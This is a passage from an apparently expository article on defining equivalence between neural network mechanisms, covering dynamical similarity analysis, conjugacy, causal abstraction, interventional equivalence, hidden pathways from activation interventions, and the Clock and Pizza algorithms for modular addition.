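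In a larger task, a network receives two pulses and must produce a third after the same interval. Some networks follow a single path through state space during both intervals, and others use a separate region for each. Turner and colleagues summarised each network's responses, including those to intervals longer than any in training, as a small graph. Four graphs account for 93% of 400 networks. Turner and colleagues suspect that the choice of task explains much of the contrast with the 2019 result, because the earlier tasks require an informative output at every step and theirs require one only at the end of a trial.

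Other researchers have also found that networks can solve the same task in different ways. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), only some of the trained networks develop codes based on the timing of oscillations. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task with the same loss function developed different internal structures.

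Fixed points may not be necessary even in the classic tasks. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes training networks one after another, penalising each for activity that can be linearly predicted from the activity of earlier networks. The later networks solve the tasks without fixed-point attractors or slowly moving states, and tend to hold information in changing patterns of activity. The uniformity that Maheswaranathan and colleagues observed could therefore arise partly because ordinary training finds the same kind of solution first.

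### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

A search for fixed points requires access to the update rule f. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) proposed Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which needs only recorded activity. DSA relies on the Koopman operator, which describes a system through measurements of its state s. The operator takes a measurement u(s) and returns u(f(s)), the value of u one step later. This operation is linear even when f is not, because the next value of a sum of measurements is the sum of their next values.

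For example, take a system with two variables that updates x to x/2 and y to y/3 + x². The square makes the rule nonlinear. If we also record z = x², the three measurements follow a linear rule:

x → x/2

y → y/3 + z

z → z/4

A 3 × 3 matrix now describes the system exactly. Most nonlinear systems would need infinitely many measurements, so in practice researchers fit a finite approximation.

DSA builds its measurements by stacking the current activations with those from earlier steps. It compresses the result to a chosen number of coordinates, rescales these to equal variance, and fits the matrix K that best predicts their next values. The distance between networks M and N is then

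d = min ‖K_M − C K_N C⁻¹‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and the minimum is over all orthogonal matrices C, which are rotations and reflections. A variant measures the angle between the two matrices, from 0 to π.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 flip-flop networks with 50 units each. The DSA distances were close to zero, and a classifier could barely identify a network's architecture from them, though it could do so easily from a geometric distance. The researchers also compared three types of system: one with two stable states, one with a line of fixed points, and one with a single stable state. The first two correspond to the tanh and linear parity systems with the input held at 0. Although the researchers chose inputs that made the average trajectories indistinguishable, DSA separated the three types almost perfectly because noise pushed individual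 runs off the average.

They also studied a network whose fixed points form a ring. When they deformed the ring without breaking it, the angle stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. When they started from a line of fixed points and gradually joined its ends, the angle stayed near zero until the ring was almost complete, then jumped to nearly π/2. These results are encouraging, but *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) points out that researchers must tune the number of past steps in the measurements to capture nonlinear dynamics.

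### Why the distance does not settle the question

In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) argue that neither a small nor a large DSA distance shows whether two systems are conjugate. If h is a conjugacy from M to N, it turns each measurement v of N's state into the measurement v(h(s)) of M's state, and this operation aligns the two Koopman operators. DSA looks for a rotation instead. The distance can be small because of a rotation that doesn't correspond to any map between states, and it can be large because the map between states doesn't act as a rotation.

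Two systems can be a small distance apart without being conjugate. Godara and colleagues compare two that shift an infinite sequence by one place at each step. One uses sequences of 0s and 1s, the other uses 0s, 1s and 2s, and each also carries a bit that never changes. The infinite-dimensional counterpart of a rotation aligns their exact Koopman operators perfectly. But a shift leaves only constant sequences unchanged, so the binary system has four fixed points and the ternary system has six, which means they can't be conjugate. The rotation can still align them because it doesn't have to preserve products, whereas a relabelling of states must turn the product of two measurements into the product of the relabelled measurements.

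A large distance doesn't prove that two systems have different dynamics, because a change of units alone can produce one. Suppose a system updates u to u/2 + v and v to v/4. If we record w = v/10 instead of v, the same system updates u to u/2 + 10w and w to w/4. The two matrices have Frobenius norms of about 1.15 and 10.02. Rotations don't change this norm, so the distance is at least 8.8, even though the system is the same. DSA's rescaling to equal variance removes this difference when both recordings cover the same runs, but it can't undo every nonlinear change of coordinates.

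Ostrow and colleagues had noted that C could range over all invertible matrices if one only wants to identify conjugacy. That would solve the problem with units but not the one with the shifted sequences, because the larger set of matrices still includes the misleading rotation. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) chooses the number of coordinates automatically and speeds up the search for C, but it still looks for an orthogonal or nearly orthogonal matrix, so it has the same weakness.

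### Searching over maps between states

Godara and colleagues' replacement, Conjugacy-based Similarity Analysis (CSA), starts with a family of candidate maps h_θ, where θ stands for adjustable parameters. For each candidate, it fits a matrix P_θ that predicts N's measurements at h_θ(s) from M's measurements at s. The score is the smallest value of

‖P_θ K_M − K_N P_θ‖ / ‖P_θ‖

over all θ. Every P_θ comes from an actual map between states, so the search can't choose an arbitrary rotation.

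Their first experiment used ten versions of the logistic map, x → kx(1 − x), with k ranging from 2, where the state settles, to 4, where it is chaotic. They transformed one copy of each with x + θ sin(πx), which produces a conjugate system, and checked whether the pattern of distances among the ten stayed the same. As they increased θ to 0.30, the correlation between the old and new distances stayed close to 1 for CSA but fell below 0.5 for DSA. CSA also recovered the value of θ.

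They then kept the systems the same and changed the measurements, using waves for one copy and polynomials for the other. The correlation was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA. In a final experiment, they built the measurements from past steps, as DSA normally does, and compared simple contracting systems with conjugate copies. As the copies became more distorted, CSA's distance never exceeded about 0.08, while DSA's rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8. Godara and colleagues left out the rescaling to equal variance in this experiment, so their implementation may explain part of the gap.

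All of these systems have a single variable, and the family of maps given to CSA always contained the correct one. In general, a large CSA distance may only mean that the family is too small. For example, one of the contracting systems halves the distance to its fixed point at each step, and another multiplies it by 0.8. They are conjugate through a power function, much like s/2 and r/8 above. But no map in that experiment's family connects them, because those maps are smooth with smooth inverses and therefore preserve the contraction rate at the fixed point. For networks with many units, Godara and colleagues suggest using invertible neural networks as the candidate maps, but they haven't tested this.

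Their objection also applies to an earlier study. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks and found that harder tasks made the dynamics more alike and the weights less alike. They measured dynamics with DSA, so the smaller distances don't establish that more of the networks are conjugate. However, a separate result supports their view that the dynamics became more alike. On trials longer than those in training, errors varied less between networks when the task was harder.

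Neither distance, as defined above, treats inputs separately from the state. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes a version of DSA that does. It fits a rule of the form V → AV + Bx, where V is the state and x is the input (*Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, 2026), and gives separate distances for the state and input parts. A rule of this form can't represent parity unless the measurements include products of state and input. An input of 1 must take the linear system from 1 to −1 and from −1 to 1, so the same B would have to subtract 2 in one case and add 2 in the other.

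### Layers or tokens as time

Ostrow and colleagues applied DSA only to recurrent networks but write that it also works for generative transformers. To apply it to a transformer, one first has to decide what counts as a step. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) survey neural architectures in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* and class ordinary feedforward networks as static because these networks carry no state from one evaluation to the next. They group transformers generating text with models that operate over a sequence of positions, since one can describe their computation as recurrent.

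If each token (a word or piece of a word) is a step, the state consists of the stored activations from all earlier tokens, and the update rule is the same at every step. But this state grows with each token, so it never returns to an earlier value and has no fixed points or cycles. Researchers can find these only in a summary of the state, such as the activations at the latest position.

If each layer is a step, the state keeps its size, but the rule changes because each layer has its own weights. We could allow a different map at each layer and require

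hₗ₊₁(fₗ(s)) = gₗ(hₗ(s))

where fₗ and gₗ are the rules of the two networks at layer l. This condition can be almost empty. If all the layers are invertible, with continuous inverses, and the states have the same dimension, we can choose any h₀ and calculate the later maps from the equation, whatever the networks compute. A comparison across layers therefore needs a further restriction, such as a single map for all layers or a requirement that the maps preserve the outputs.

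Choosing to compare networks across tokens or across layers can also change which algorithm the comparison finds. Li and colleagues' transformers track permutations by combining them into blocks across layers. A recurrent network that updates the arrangement after each permutation could match the arrangements decoded from these transformers across tokens, but it has nothing that corresponds to the blocks.

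## What makes two mechanisms respond alike to interventions?

Conjugate systems evolve alike from every pair of matched states, but a researcher who changes one unit in each may still see different effects. Interventional equivalence compares those effects directly. For two causal models M and N with the same variables, Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, write the condition as

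P_M(X | do(X_I = v)) = P_N(X | do(X_I = v))

for every subset I of the variables and all values v. Here X stands for all the variables together, and do(X_I = v) means that someone fixes the variables in I at v, which is known as a perfect intervention.

### Same data, different arrows

Observations alone can't establish interventional equivalence. Bongers and colleagues describe three models with the same joint distribution: one where X₁ causes X₂, one where X₂ causes X₁, and one where each causes the other. The table below gives an example with independent, normally distributed noise terms E₁ and E₂, both with mean 0. In every row, X₁ has variance 1, X₂ has variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so no amount of data collected without intervening could distinguish the models.

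| Rules | Variances of E₁ and E₂ | Mean of X₂ after setting X₁ to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ = E₁, X₂ = X₁ + E₂ | 1 and 1 | 4 |
| X₁ = X₂/2 + E₁, X₂ = E₂ | 1/2 and 2 | 0 |
| X₁ = X₂/3 + E₁, X₂ = X₁/2 + E₂ | 5/9 and 5/4 | 2 |

All three models give X₂ an expected value of 4 when X₁ is observed to be 4, but they give three different expected values when someone sets X₁ to 4.

Two models can also respond alike to every perfect intervention and still differ. Let E₁ and E₂ be independent fair coins with the values 1 and −1. One model has the rules X₁ = E₁ and X₂ = X₁E₂, and the other has X₁ = E₁ and X₂ = E₂. In both models, setting X₁ to either value leaves X₂ a fair coin, and setting X₂ has no effect on X₁. The models are therefore interventionally equivalent, although only the first has an arrow from X₁ to X₂. They also differ in individual cases. If X₁ and X₂ were both 1 and X₁ had instead been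 −1, X₂ would have been −1 in the first model and 1 in the second.

Bongers and colleagues use a stricter definition of a cause, in which X₁ is a direct cause of X₂ only if some change to X₁ alters the distribution of X₂ while all other variables stay fixed. By this definition, X₁ isn't a direct cause of X₂ in either coin model. They prove that interventionally equivalent models always have the same direct causes, and therefore the same graph of direct causes, provided that no variable's rule refers to its own value.

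With neural networks, a researcher can often avoid the problem with the coins, because the input and the weights usually determine every activation. Suppose two networks follow the two sets of rules and take E₁ and E₂ as inputs. A researcher who averaged the outputs after each intervention would find no difference between the networks, but comparing them one input at a time would show that they disagree on every input when X₁ is set to −1.

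### Models with different variables

Two networks rarely have the same variables, and a network never has the same variables as the algorithm that describes it. Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations for such pairs in 2017. An exact transformation consists of a state map τ, which turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simpler one, and an intervention map ω, which does the same for interventions. For every allowed intervention i on the detailed model, it requires

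P(τ(X) | do(i)) = P(Y | do(ω(i)))

where X is the state of the detailed model and Y is the state of the simpler one. The map ω must also reach every allowed intervention on the simpler model and preserve order. If one intervention fixes everything that another fixes and more besides, the same must hold for their translations.

Causal abstraction rests on the same idea. In a post on the Alignment Forum that compares ways of testing interpretability hypotheses, a researcher who signs as Erik describes a version for models without randomness. Let Mᵢ(x) be the values of all of M's variables on the input x after the intervention i. A simpler model N is a causal abstraction of M if

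τ(Mᵢ(x)) = N_ω(i)(x)

for every input x and every allowed intervention i. Intervening on M and then summarising gives the same result as summarising the intervention and then performing it on N. In this version τ has a separate part for each variable of N and leaves the output unchanged, and it also determines ω. If i sets part of the network to some value, ω(i) sets the corresponding variable to the summary of that value.

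For example, suppose a network computes two numbers u and v from its input and outputs y = u + v. The simpler model has one variable s, which stands for u + v, and outputs s. Setting u to 1 and v to 3 gives an output of 4 in the network, and setting s to 4 gives the same output in the simpler model. Now suppose that the network outputs u + 2v instead, and that u and v are equal on every input. The rule y = 1.5s predicts the output correctly on every run without an intervention. But setting (u, v) to (1, 3) gives 7 and setting it to (3, 1) gives 5. Both settings correspond to s = 4, so no rule that computes y from s can satisfy the condition.

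The allowed interventions matter even in the successful case. Setting only u to 1 makes s equal to 1 + v, which still depends on the input. No intervention that fixes s at a constant has this effect. We can exclude such partial changes, or allow interventions that replace one rule with another. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory of causal abstraction to interventions that transform the rules in any way. In their framework, setting u alone can correspond to giving s a new rule.

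### Beckers's alternative

Even agreement on every intervention may not capture everything about how the variables work together. In *Equivalent Causal Models*, Beckers (2020) looks for a definition under which two models agree on all the essential causal information that their common variables can express. He considers only models without randomness or feedback loops. He wants a model with the rule E = C to count as equivalent, with respect to C and E, to one with the rules D = C and E = D. The number of steps between two variables is inessential, since one could always find another step. By this standard, an extra layer that only passes a value along makes no difference to a network's mechanism.

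Joseph Halpern's definition of conservative equivalence requires two models to agree on their common variables after every intervention on them, in every context. This is interventional equivalence checked one input at a time. Beckers argues that Halpern's definition is too weak, and gives an example with true-or-false variables. In the smaller model, E is true if A, C or F is true. The larger model has an extra variable B, which is true when A is true and C is false, and E is true if B, C or F is true. Interventions on A, C and F have the same effect on E in both models, because E is true whenever C is true, and B equals A whenever C is false.

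However, A has a different role in the two models. When A and C are both true, each makes E true by itself in the smaller model. In the larger model, A can affect E only through B, and C blocks B, so only C makes E true. Beckers captures this difference with sufficiency. A set of values is directly sufficient for a result if it guarantees the result whatever values the other variables take, and sufficient if a chain of directly sufficient sets leads from it to the result. The value A = true is sufficient for E = true only in the smaller model.

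Two models are functionally equivalent if the same values of the common variables are sufficient for the same results, and Beckers proves that this implies conservative equivalence. He also requires structural equivalence, which means that the same changes in value can lead, step by step, to the same other changes in both models. Functional equivalence doesn't guarantee structural equivalence, because a variable can influence another in one model but not in a functionally equivalent one.

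No experiment on A, C, E and F alone could reveal the difference in A's role. Beckers's definition therefore suits a researcher who can look inside a system and find B, as anyone with a network's weights can in principle. An auditor who can only manipulate these four variables could never verify that the definition is satisfied. Beckers bases the requirement on an intuition about A's role, and he doesn't present his definition as final.

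### The parity machines under intervention

The four parity machines match in their outputs and transitions, but some of them respond differently to interventions. A keeps a running bit p, B stores the whole string, C keeps p and an idle copy q, and D stores its inputs, recomputes the parity from them at every step and records the result. We can compare B, C and D with A by computing the interchange intervention accuracy on four cases.

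The base run reads 1, 0, 1 and outputs 0. After its second bit, we replace part of the machine's state with the same part from a source run that has also read two bits, then feed in the final 1. If the swapped part plays the role of p, the output should be the source's parity XOR 1.

| Bits in the source run | Prediction from A | B: stored string swapped | C: p swapped | C: q swapped | D: recorded parity swapped |
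|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Neither q nor D's recorded parity has any effect, despite the 50% accuracy. The correct cases are those in which the source has the same parity as the base run, so the swap shouldn't change the output. On the two swaps that should change it, the accuracy is zero.

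Changing q in C corresponds to doing nothing in A, so A is a causal abstraction of C if the state map keeps p and discards q. In D, changing an earlier recorded parity doesn't change the later ones, so these records can't be A's running bit. D passes the test if we swap its first two stored inputs instead, because the next total depends on them. The experiment therefore rules out the claim that the recorded parities hold the running bit, but D may still match A under another alignment.

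B matches A when we replace its whole string, since every string corresponds to one value of p. But we can also change single bits in B. Setting the second bit to 1 flips the parity if that bit was 0 and has no effect if it was 1. In A, the corresponding change to p would depend on the second input, which A no longer stores. A is a causal abstraction of B only for an intervention set that excludes single-bit changes, just as the model with s excluded changes to u alone.

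Even 100% accuracy doesn't establish causal abstraction, as Erik points out, because the test compares only final outputs. If a network and an algorithm both always output 0, every swap gives the predicted result, whatever the algorithm's intermediate steps are. Full causal abstraction requires the intermediate variables to match as well.

Erik also describes a local test that does check them. For each variable in the algorithm, the test compares two results: one from applying the network's rule and summarising its output, and the other from summarising the rule's inputs and applying the algorithm's rule to the summary. If the two results agree exactly in every possible state, the full condition follows. If they agree only approximately, or if only a limited sample of states is checked, a model can pass the local test and fail the full one, or the reverse.

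### Two ways to store two bits

A simple example shows why conjugacy doesn't guarantee interventional equivalence. Two systems receive bits on two channels, x and y, and output the parity of the bits on channel y. System M stores one parity per channel:

p → p XOR x

q → q XOR y

System N stores p and r, where r is p XOR q:

p → p XOR x

r → r XOR x XOR y

M outputs q, and N outputs p XOR r, which is the same bit. The invertible map from (p, q) to (p, p XOR q) turns M's rules into N's, so the systems are conjugate on all their states.

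Suppose every stored bit is 0. If we set M's whole state to (1, 0) and N's to its counterpart, (1, 1), the outputs agree from then on. If we instead set only p to 1 in each system, both store (1, 0), but M still outputs 0 while N now outputs 1. The systems are therefore interventionally equivalent for changes to the whole state, but not for changes to single components. Pairing the components differently doesn't make them equivalent for single-component changes, because a 1 on channel x alone changes only p in M but both p and r in N.

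This matters for editing networks. A researcher can correct p in M without side effects, but the same edit in N also corrupts the information about channel y. They could match M's behaviour in N by changing p and r together. Whether that counts as the same intervention depends on which recodings the comparison allows, and allowing all of them would make the comparison too easy to pass.

### Finding an intervention that separates two models

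Several candidate models may fit everything a researcher has observed. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for choosing interventions that distinguish them. Each intervention has a cost, which in the basic version depends on how many variables it changes from their observed values. The separation cost of two candidates is the lowest cost of any intervention on which their answers differ. For example, suppose a and b are both observed to be 0, and one candidate has the rule y = 0 while the other has y = a AND b. Changing a or b alone gives y = 0 under both rules, so an intervention must change both to separate the candidates. If each change costs 1, the separation cost is 2.

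The procedure starts with a cost limit R. It chooses an intervention within this limit for which at least two candidate models predict different results, performs it on the real system and discards every candidate whose prediction was wrong. It repeats this until all remaining candidates make the same predictions for every allowed intervention within the limit. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that if the true model is among the candidates, these shared predictions are correct, even for interventions that nobody performed. This is because the true model always predicts correctly, so it is never discarded, and the other remaining candidates make the same predictions as it does.

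Each step discards at least one candidate, so n candidates require at most n − 1 interventions, with a total cost of at most (n − 1)R. If interventions within R can divide the candidates into C groups, and each intervention gives a yes-or-no answer, any method needs at least log₂ C interventions in the worst case. Deciding whether two models have a separating intervention below a given cost is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This holds even if each variable has at most two causes, but exhaustive search is feasible if there is a fixed limit on how many variables an intervention may change.

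The basic theorem applies to models with binary variables and no feedback loops, and it requires exact observations of the real system. Khanzadeh and colleagues also assume that the researcher knows which variables feed into which and the form of the noise. They extend the result to continuous variables, where the remaining candidates agree with the real system up to a chosen tolerance. They also extend it to noisy observations, where the guarantee holds with a chosen probability. In every version, the true model has to be among the initial candidates.

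The procedure was tested on networks that read images of three handwritten digits. The first digit, the pointer, selects the left digit if it is below 5 and the right digit otherwise. The label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the observed images, large digits were close to red and small digits close to green, so a network could use either shape or colour to predict the label. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. When a single digit was recoloured or replaced, their answers differed from the shape-based label in 26% of cases. Testing on more images with the original colour pattern would not have revealed these errors.

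Khanzadeh and colleagues then audited 18 networks built so that a single unit carries each digit's reading. At the cost limit for the main results, the procedure needed 13.6 edits per image on average. The true model was among the candidates for 96% of the observed images, and in all 1,728 runs on those images, the remaining candidates matched the network on every allowed intervention. The average cost was 4.0, compared with 33.9 for interventions chosen at random.

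In three of the audit's 18 networks, the true model was missing from the candidates. The pointer digit reached the output through a second path, so the unit that was supposed to carry its reading had no effect, like q in machine C. All the candidates gave this unit an effect, and because they agreed, the procedure was not led to test it. Even when the cost limit was raised and direct changes to the unit were allowed, 97% of runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these, which is a reason to include some tests on which all the candidates agree.

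### Should unnatural activations count?

Interventions can distinguish between models that fit the same observations, because intervening creates situations that don't otherwise arise. Interventions inside a network often create activations that the network would never produce by itself. Researchers disagree about how much such experiments reveal about the network's normal mechanism.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that unnatural activations are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. One activation lies on the right edge, at (r, 0), and another at the top, at (0, r). If we combine the first coordinate of the right-edge activation with the second coordinate of the top one, we get (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.4r from its centre.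 They prove that swapping coordinates can produce activations outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common intervention methods on real models, and all three moved activations away from the natural distribution.

Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer ignores a direction, moving along it changes nothing downstream. But others can activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays silent on natural inputs. In their example, a layer with four values h₁ to h₄ feeds three units:

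u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the three units is positive. Natural inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate u₁ and u₂ respectively. Natural inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the units. u₃ is inactive in all four cases.

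A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The answer changes to "A", but only because u₃ is now 0.5, while u₁ and u₂ are still 0. The network never uses u₃ to recognise a natural A. Adding the same difference to the second B activation also gives "A", but through u₁, and both would count as successes in an accuracy score.

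But banning all unnatural states would rule out some of the most informative experiments. When machine D has read 1, 0 and we overwrite its recorded parity with 0, the record contradicts the stored inputs, which never happens in an undisturbed run. The states of C in which p and q differ are equally unnatural. Without such states, we couldn't discover that D's record and C's copy have no effect. Grant and colleagues accept that a researcher may want to intervene on a direction to check that it has no effect on the network, and they conclude that whether a departure from natural states is harmful depends on the claim being made.

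It is unclear how often hidden pathways mislead researchers in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that Makelov and colleagues constructed an intervention that succeeds through a dormant pathway, and that Wu and colleagues disputed how common such cases are. To study the problem with known answers, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in their tests, so the models' answers didn't change. Switching a pathway off showed whether a successful intervention had depended on it.

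They paid particular attention to distributed alignment search, a method that uses optimisation to find the directions in a network's activations that correspond to an algorithm's variable. The search rewards the right output, whether or not the model usually reaches it by the same route. On a task that required choosing between "he" and "she", planted pathways that pushed individual units outside their normal range supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of the method's successes. On a task about matching verbs to their subjects, they did so in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but up to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

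Measuring how far an activation lies from natural ones didn't identify the misleading successes. On the pronoun task, the misleading successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did, by two standard distance measures. Liu and Chen had better results when they restricted each unit later in the network to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test identified most of the planted pathways that pushed single units out of range, but it was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

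In the original models, without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on units outside their normal range, which suggests that such cases are rare. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on the verb task, where about 30% of successful interventions showed signs of a hidden pathway when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the most important natural directions. However, the same check had detected at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that worked through unusual combinations, so the low rates provide almost no evidence about how common those pathways are.

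GPT-2 gives the same outputs on every test prompt with or without the planted units. The two versions are interventionally equivalent if the intervention set includes only changes that leave the planted units inactive, but not if it also includes a change that activates one. The smaller set may be enough to explain how GPT-2 answers those prompts. Someone who plans to edit the model needs the larger set, because an edit can activate pathways that ordinary prompts don't.

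### Which equivalence implies which

The conditions in the table below follow from the definitions. For example, dynamically equivalent systems respond alike to interventions on the whole state because h maps each new state to its counterpart, and the two systems then evolve alike. The last two rows come from Bongers and colleagues and apply to models with the same variables. Counterfactual equivalence means that the models also make the same predictions about what would have happened in the same case if something had been different.

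| If two systems have | they also have | provided that | Example where this fails without the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition equivalence | Label equivalence | no further condition | |
| Label equivalence | Transition equivalence | the labels are the outputs and agree on every string | A and a copy that always outputs 0 after 100 bits, compared on shorter strings |
| Dynamical equivalence | Transition equivalence | h matches the start states and preserves outputs | A and a copy that starts at 1 |
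| Transition equivalence | Dynamical equivalence | the matching is one-to-one, continuous in both directions and covers every state in the claim | The linear and tanh parity systems |
| Dynamical equivalence | Interventional equivalence | h preserves outputs, and either interventions replace the whole state or h maps each component to a single component | The systems storing (p, q) and (p, p XOR q) |
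| Interventional equivalence | Label equivalence | the set includes doing nothing on every input considered, and the comparison covers the labels | A and a copy that starts at 1, compared only after someone sets p |
| Interventional equivalence | Dynamical equivalence | interventions can set any whole state and correspond one-to-one, continuously in both directions, and the comparison covers the whole next state | A and B, when interventions replace B's whole string |
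| Counterfactual equivalence | Interventional equivalence | no further condition | |
| Interventional equivalence | The same observational distribution | no further condition | |

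## Why does the answer change with causal level and resolution?

Every test described so far compares variables that someone has chosen. Sun and Toneva prove that if we instead count two networks as the same whenever they match at some causal level, any two networks with the same outputs are equivalent. Such networks always match at the least detailed level from the first section, which has a single variable. At that level, gap-and-sum and compare-and-pick, the two programs for finding the larger of two numbers, are both described as y = max(a, b). We can then intervene only on the input and the output, and these interventions have the same effects in both programs.

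Banning one-variable descriptions doesn't solve the problem. Sun and Toneva show that for any two networks with the same outputs, we can build a third that runs both and averages their answers. The average matches the original outputs because the two answers are always the same, and both original networks are abstractions of the third. The proof again covers only interventions on the input and the output. If we change the gap from 3 to 8 on the inputs 2 and 5, gap-and-sum returns 7.5, but a network that averages the two programs returns (7.5 + 5) / 2 = 6.25.

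The last part of their theorem states that if two circuits have the same outputs, and each has an idle variable that doesn't affect its output, an invertible translation exists between their states. This is possible because a single real number can hold the information in several. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.123 and 0.456 gives 0.142536. The translation packs everything that one circuit computes between input and output into the idle variable of the other. Requiring the translation to be continuous in both directions, as dynamical equivalence does, would exclude this packing.

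Sun and Toneva conclude that we must fix the variables before comparing two networks, and also restrict the alignment maps. They use the term "interpretation" instead of "algorithm" because an interpretation belongs to a particular level. The drawback is that one network can have several correct interpretations.

At the opposite extreme, we compare every weight and the alignment map changes nothing, so two networks match only if their weights are identical. In the maximum network from the first section, we could double h₁ and halve its weight in the output. The network would still add the gap to the sum, but with different weights. Reordering the units in a layer also changes the list of weights without changing the computation, and ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders. Two training runs with different random seeds will practically never end with identical weights, even if they learn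 the same algorithm.

The theorem shows that we need to choose a level, but not which one. Arenas, Battiston and Gabrielli (2026), in *When higher-order interactions matter*, discuss the same problem in network science, where researchers ask whether models of pairwise contact can replace models of group contact. They describe a pairwise epidemic model that closely reproduces the long-run level of infection in a group model, but not the course of the outbreak. The two are equivalent for someone who only needs the long-run level. Arenas and colleagues also warn that simplifying one part of a model can complicate another. In one exact conversion from groups to pairs, link strengths generally have to change with the state of the whole system. Similarly, a description of a neural network with fewer variables usually needs more complicated rules.

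### Clock and Pizza

In modular addition, numbers wrap around after a fixed value, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. A network trained on this task receives two numbers, a and b, and scores each possible answer c. Its answer is the c with the highest score. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 58 in this way and described two algorithms that solve the task.

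Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle, with a at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus (59 in these experiments) and k is a whole number that can differ between circles. The Clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points in a way that adds their angles. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle. The midpoint is always on the line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, so the line reveals the sum. But the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the side of the centre it falls on, depend on a − b. The network uses absolute values to remove the effect of the side. The two algorithms give these scores:

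Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the following pairs all add up to 10:

| Pair | a − b | Clock's score for 10 | Pizza's score for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 6 | −2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3, 7 | −4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2, 8 | −6 | 1 | 0 |

For the first three pairs, both algorithms choose 10. The numbers 2 and 8 lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and Pizza gives every answer a score of 0. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the extra factor falls to about 0.03 for the pairs closest to opposite. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k, because pairs that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

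The Clock algorithm requires multiplication, which a transformer's attention can perform. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which two ReLU units can compute, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Zhong and colleagues therefore compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant and so couldn't multiply its inputs.

Their first measure compares the effects of small changes to the points for a and b. In the Pizza algorithm only the sum of the two points matters, so moving either point by the same small amount has the same effect, whereas in the Clock algorithm the effects generally differ. The measure is 1 when the two effects always point in the same direction. The constant-attention network scored 0.99 and the standard one 0.33. A second measure, distance irrelevance, is near 0 when a − b determines the correct answer's score and near 1 when a − b has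 little influence on it. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. When the researchers isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

Isolating a circle is also an intervention. Both networks solve the full task perfectly, but with only one circle left, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b, while the standard network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. With three circles left, the constant-attention network answered 91.4% of the questions correctly and the standard network answered all of them. So removing circles can distinguish these networks even if we record only whether each answer is right.

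Zhong and colleagues treat the dependence on a − b as the defining feature of Pizza, rather than the exact circuit that produces it. They found this dependence in networks with more complicated circuits than their simplest example, so their classification already groups different circuits together by their output patterns.

Not every network fits either description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular embeddings, which arrange the numbers on circles. Others arranged them on lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless cites Zhong and colleagues among several studies that found circular structure, and calls this structure a robust regularity. A network counted as circular only if its embeddings were at least a 99.5% match to pure waves, so a looser cutoff could raise the 34%.

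### One algorithm or two?

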